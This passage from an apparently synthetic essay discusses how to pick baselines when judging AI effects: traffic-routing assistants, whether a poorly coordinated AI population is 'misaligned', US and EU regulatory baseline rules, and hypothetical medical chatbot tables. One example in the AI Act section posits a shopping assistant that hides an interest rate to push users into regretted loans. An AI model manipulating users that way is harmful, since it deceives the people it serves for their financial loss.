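| Whether to ban the assistants | The city after a ban | 60 minutes at first |
| Whether to order a redesign | All assistants count the delay to other drivers | 42 minutes |
| Whether to coordinate them | The rota that drivers would accept | 44 minutes |
| Whether to compensate a driver | What that driver was entitled to | Depends on the driver's rights |
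| Whether to blame one developer | What that developer could have done | 46.5 minutes, if its users stayed |

Deciding who is owed compensation requires a baseline for each person. Whether the drivers who once had the side road to themselves are owed anything depends on whether they had a right to an empty road. On a public road they probably had no such right, so they are like Bob when Alice keeps her own golf clubs. If they had paid for a private road, they would be like Bob in the shop. Calculating the change in welfare shows how much the drivers lost, but not who has to bear the loss.

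How much blame a party deserves depends on what it could feasibly have done. Suppose one developer serves 10% of drivers and, acting alone, redesigns its assistant to send all of them to the highway. The average trip would fall to 46.5 minutes, but the developer's users would spend 60 minutes on the highway while everyone else spent 45 on the side road. Most of its users would presumably switch to another assistant. The developer therefore deserves little blame for refusing to do this alone, though it would deserve more if it had blocked a rule that bound every developer.

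### Is a badly coordinated population misaligned?

Some may want to call the AI population misaligned when people fare worse than they would under a coordination baseline. The best argument for this starts from a single system that drives every car in a city. If it sent everyone into a traffic jam that every passenger would pay to avoid, most people would say it was failing to do what they wanted. Dividing the same cars among five companies doesn't shorten anyone's journey. And on the two roads, every driver would prefer the 30-minute toll with its revenue shared equally.

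On the other side, every assistant on those roads does exactly what its user asked. Drivers with good maps and no AI would crowd onto the side road in the same way, and nobody would call them misaligned. Calling the assistants misaligned also suggests that developers should retrain them, when a toll would close the gap without changing them. And since hardly any group of people or machines reaches the best possible outcome, nearly every AI population would fail a test this strict.

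The shortfall alone doesn't seem enough to justify the word. A single controller could have spread the cars out, but none of the five companies could have done so alone, and the comparison with a single system leaves out this difference. The word fits better when a population's behaviour departs from what its developers and users intended, as when agents that gave acceptable answers separately settled on the opposite positions as a group. It is also more reasonable if the five companies could share a protocol but refuse to.

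Norcross's point about harm also applies here. Once someone knows that better coordination would save 8 minutes and what it would take to achieve it, they learn nothing more about the roads from the word "misaligned". People may use the word to say that developers are responsible for the loss, but that claim needs a separate argument.

### What official rules require

US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993 (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*). Their instructions are in Circular A-4. The government issued a new version in 2023 but withdrew it in January 2025 and restored the 2003 version. This changed little for baselines. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared the old version with the draft of the new one and found that both encourage agencies to use a "no-action" baseline, a forecast of the world without the regulation.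 The forecast should allow for changes in markets, in other regulations and in how many people comply. The European Commission's 2021 Better Regulation guidelines also ask for a baseline in which policy doesn't change.

"No action" here means no action by the government. The baseline for assessing an AI regulation is a world where companies keep releasing AI, so the assessment measures the effect of the regulation, not whether people are better off with AI.

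Even a no-action baseline can be ambiguous, because it could mean no agency rule or no law at all. Whittington's *Specifying the Baseline in Benefit Cost Analysis* discusses an agency that goes further than a law requires. Suppose chatbots would injure 1,000 people a year without any rules, a new law will reduce this to 700 at a cost of $10 million, and a stricter agency rule would reduce it to 400 for another $40 million. The rule prevents 300 injuries for $40 million compared with the law alone, and the law and the rule together prevent 600 for $50 million. The agency needs the first comparison to decide whether to go further, while a voter who wonders whether regulation is worthwhile may want the second. A report that credited the rule with preventing 600 injuries for $40 million would be measuring injuries against no regulation but cost against the law alone.

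Whittington argues that using several baselines should be standard practice. The future is uncertain, and groups that disagree about rights or the science may each need to see their own baseline in the analysis before they trust the result. An analyst who wants a regulation to look good can choose a forecast that makes its benefits large, but this is harder to hide when the analysis includes other forecasts.

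The AI Act gives less guidance, since its ban on manipulative AI, in force since February 2025, does not define "otherwise". Suppose the shopping assistant that talks people into a bad loan hides the interest rate, and 1,000 of its users take the loan and regret it. Without any assistant, 100 of them would have borrowed. With an assistant that disclosed the rate, 400 would have, and with a pushy human salesperson, 700. The assistant therefore changed 900, 600 or 300 decisions, depending on which of these is the baseline.

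The ban targets techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. That favours the middle figure, which compares the assistant with the same assistant without the technique. On this reading, a company couldn't excuse itself by pointing to dishonest salespeople, and it wouldn't be liable for every purchase made only because shopping has become easier. Courts may read the ban differently. The Act's requirement of significant harm needs its own baseline, since some of the 600 might otherwise have taken an even worse loan.

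### Reporting several baselines together

A report on an AI population could list the results for each baseline in one table and let decision-makers choose which baseline to use. The figures below are for hypothetical medical chatbots, in healthy days per person per year.

| Chatbots today compared with | Estimated effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| The trend before deployment | +3 | +2 to +4 |
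| A ban starting now | +4 | +1 to +7 |
| The same chatbots, but sending urgent cases to a doctor | −2 | −3 to −1 |
| The same chatbots, sharing patients' records | −3 | −7 to +1 |
| The best feasible alternative, which does both | −4 | −8 to −1 |

Together, these rows show that people are better off with the chatbots than they would be after a ban, but worse off than they would be if the chatbots referred urgent cases. Adding referrals therefore beats a ban by 4 + 2 = 6 days. The evidence for sharing records is weaker, because the range includes zero. A government might order the referrals now and test record sharing in one region first.

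Comparing the rows can also reveal mistakes. By definition, no feasible option can be better than the best feasible alternative, so the effect in the last row must be the lowest among the feasible options. If a report found that people were worse off than under a redesign companies could easily adopt, but no worse off than under the best feasible alternative, one of the two estimates would be wrong.

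When every row has the same sign, the choice of baseline doesn't affect the verdict. If all the effects were negative, including the comparison with a ban, the chatbots would be harmful by every baseline, though a redesign might still be better than a ban. If all were positive except a zero in the last row, no option on the list would be better than the chatbots.

Agreement between the rows is less reassuring if they share an assumption. Suppose the estimates for the trend and the ban are both based on the assumption that patients without a chatbot would see a doctor within a week. If the real wait is two months, both estimates understate what the chatbots do for people, and their agreement is no evidence that either is right. Whittington wants agencies to use the same assumptions about things like population and economic growth, so that readers can compare their results. With a shared assumption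 about waiting time, the table would need another version with a different wait to show whether any sign changes.
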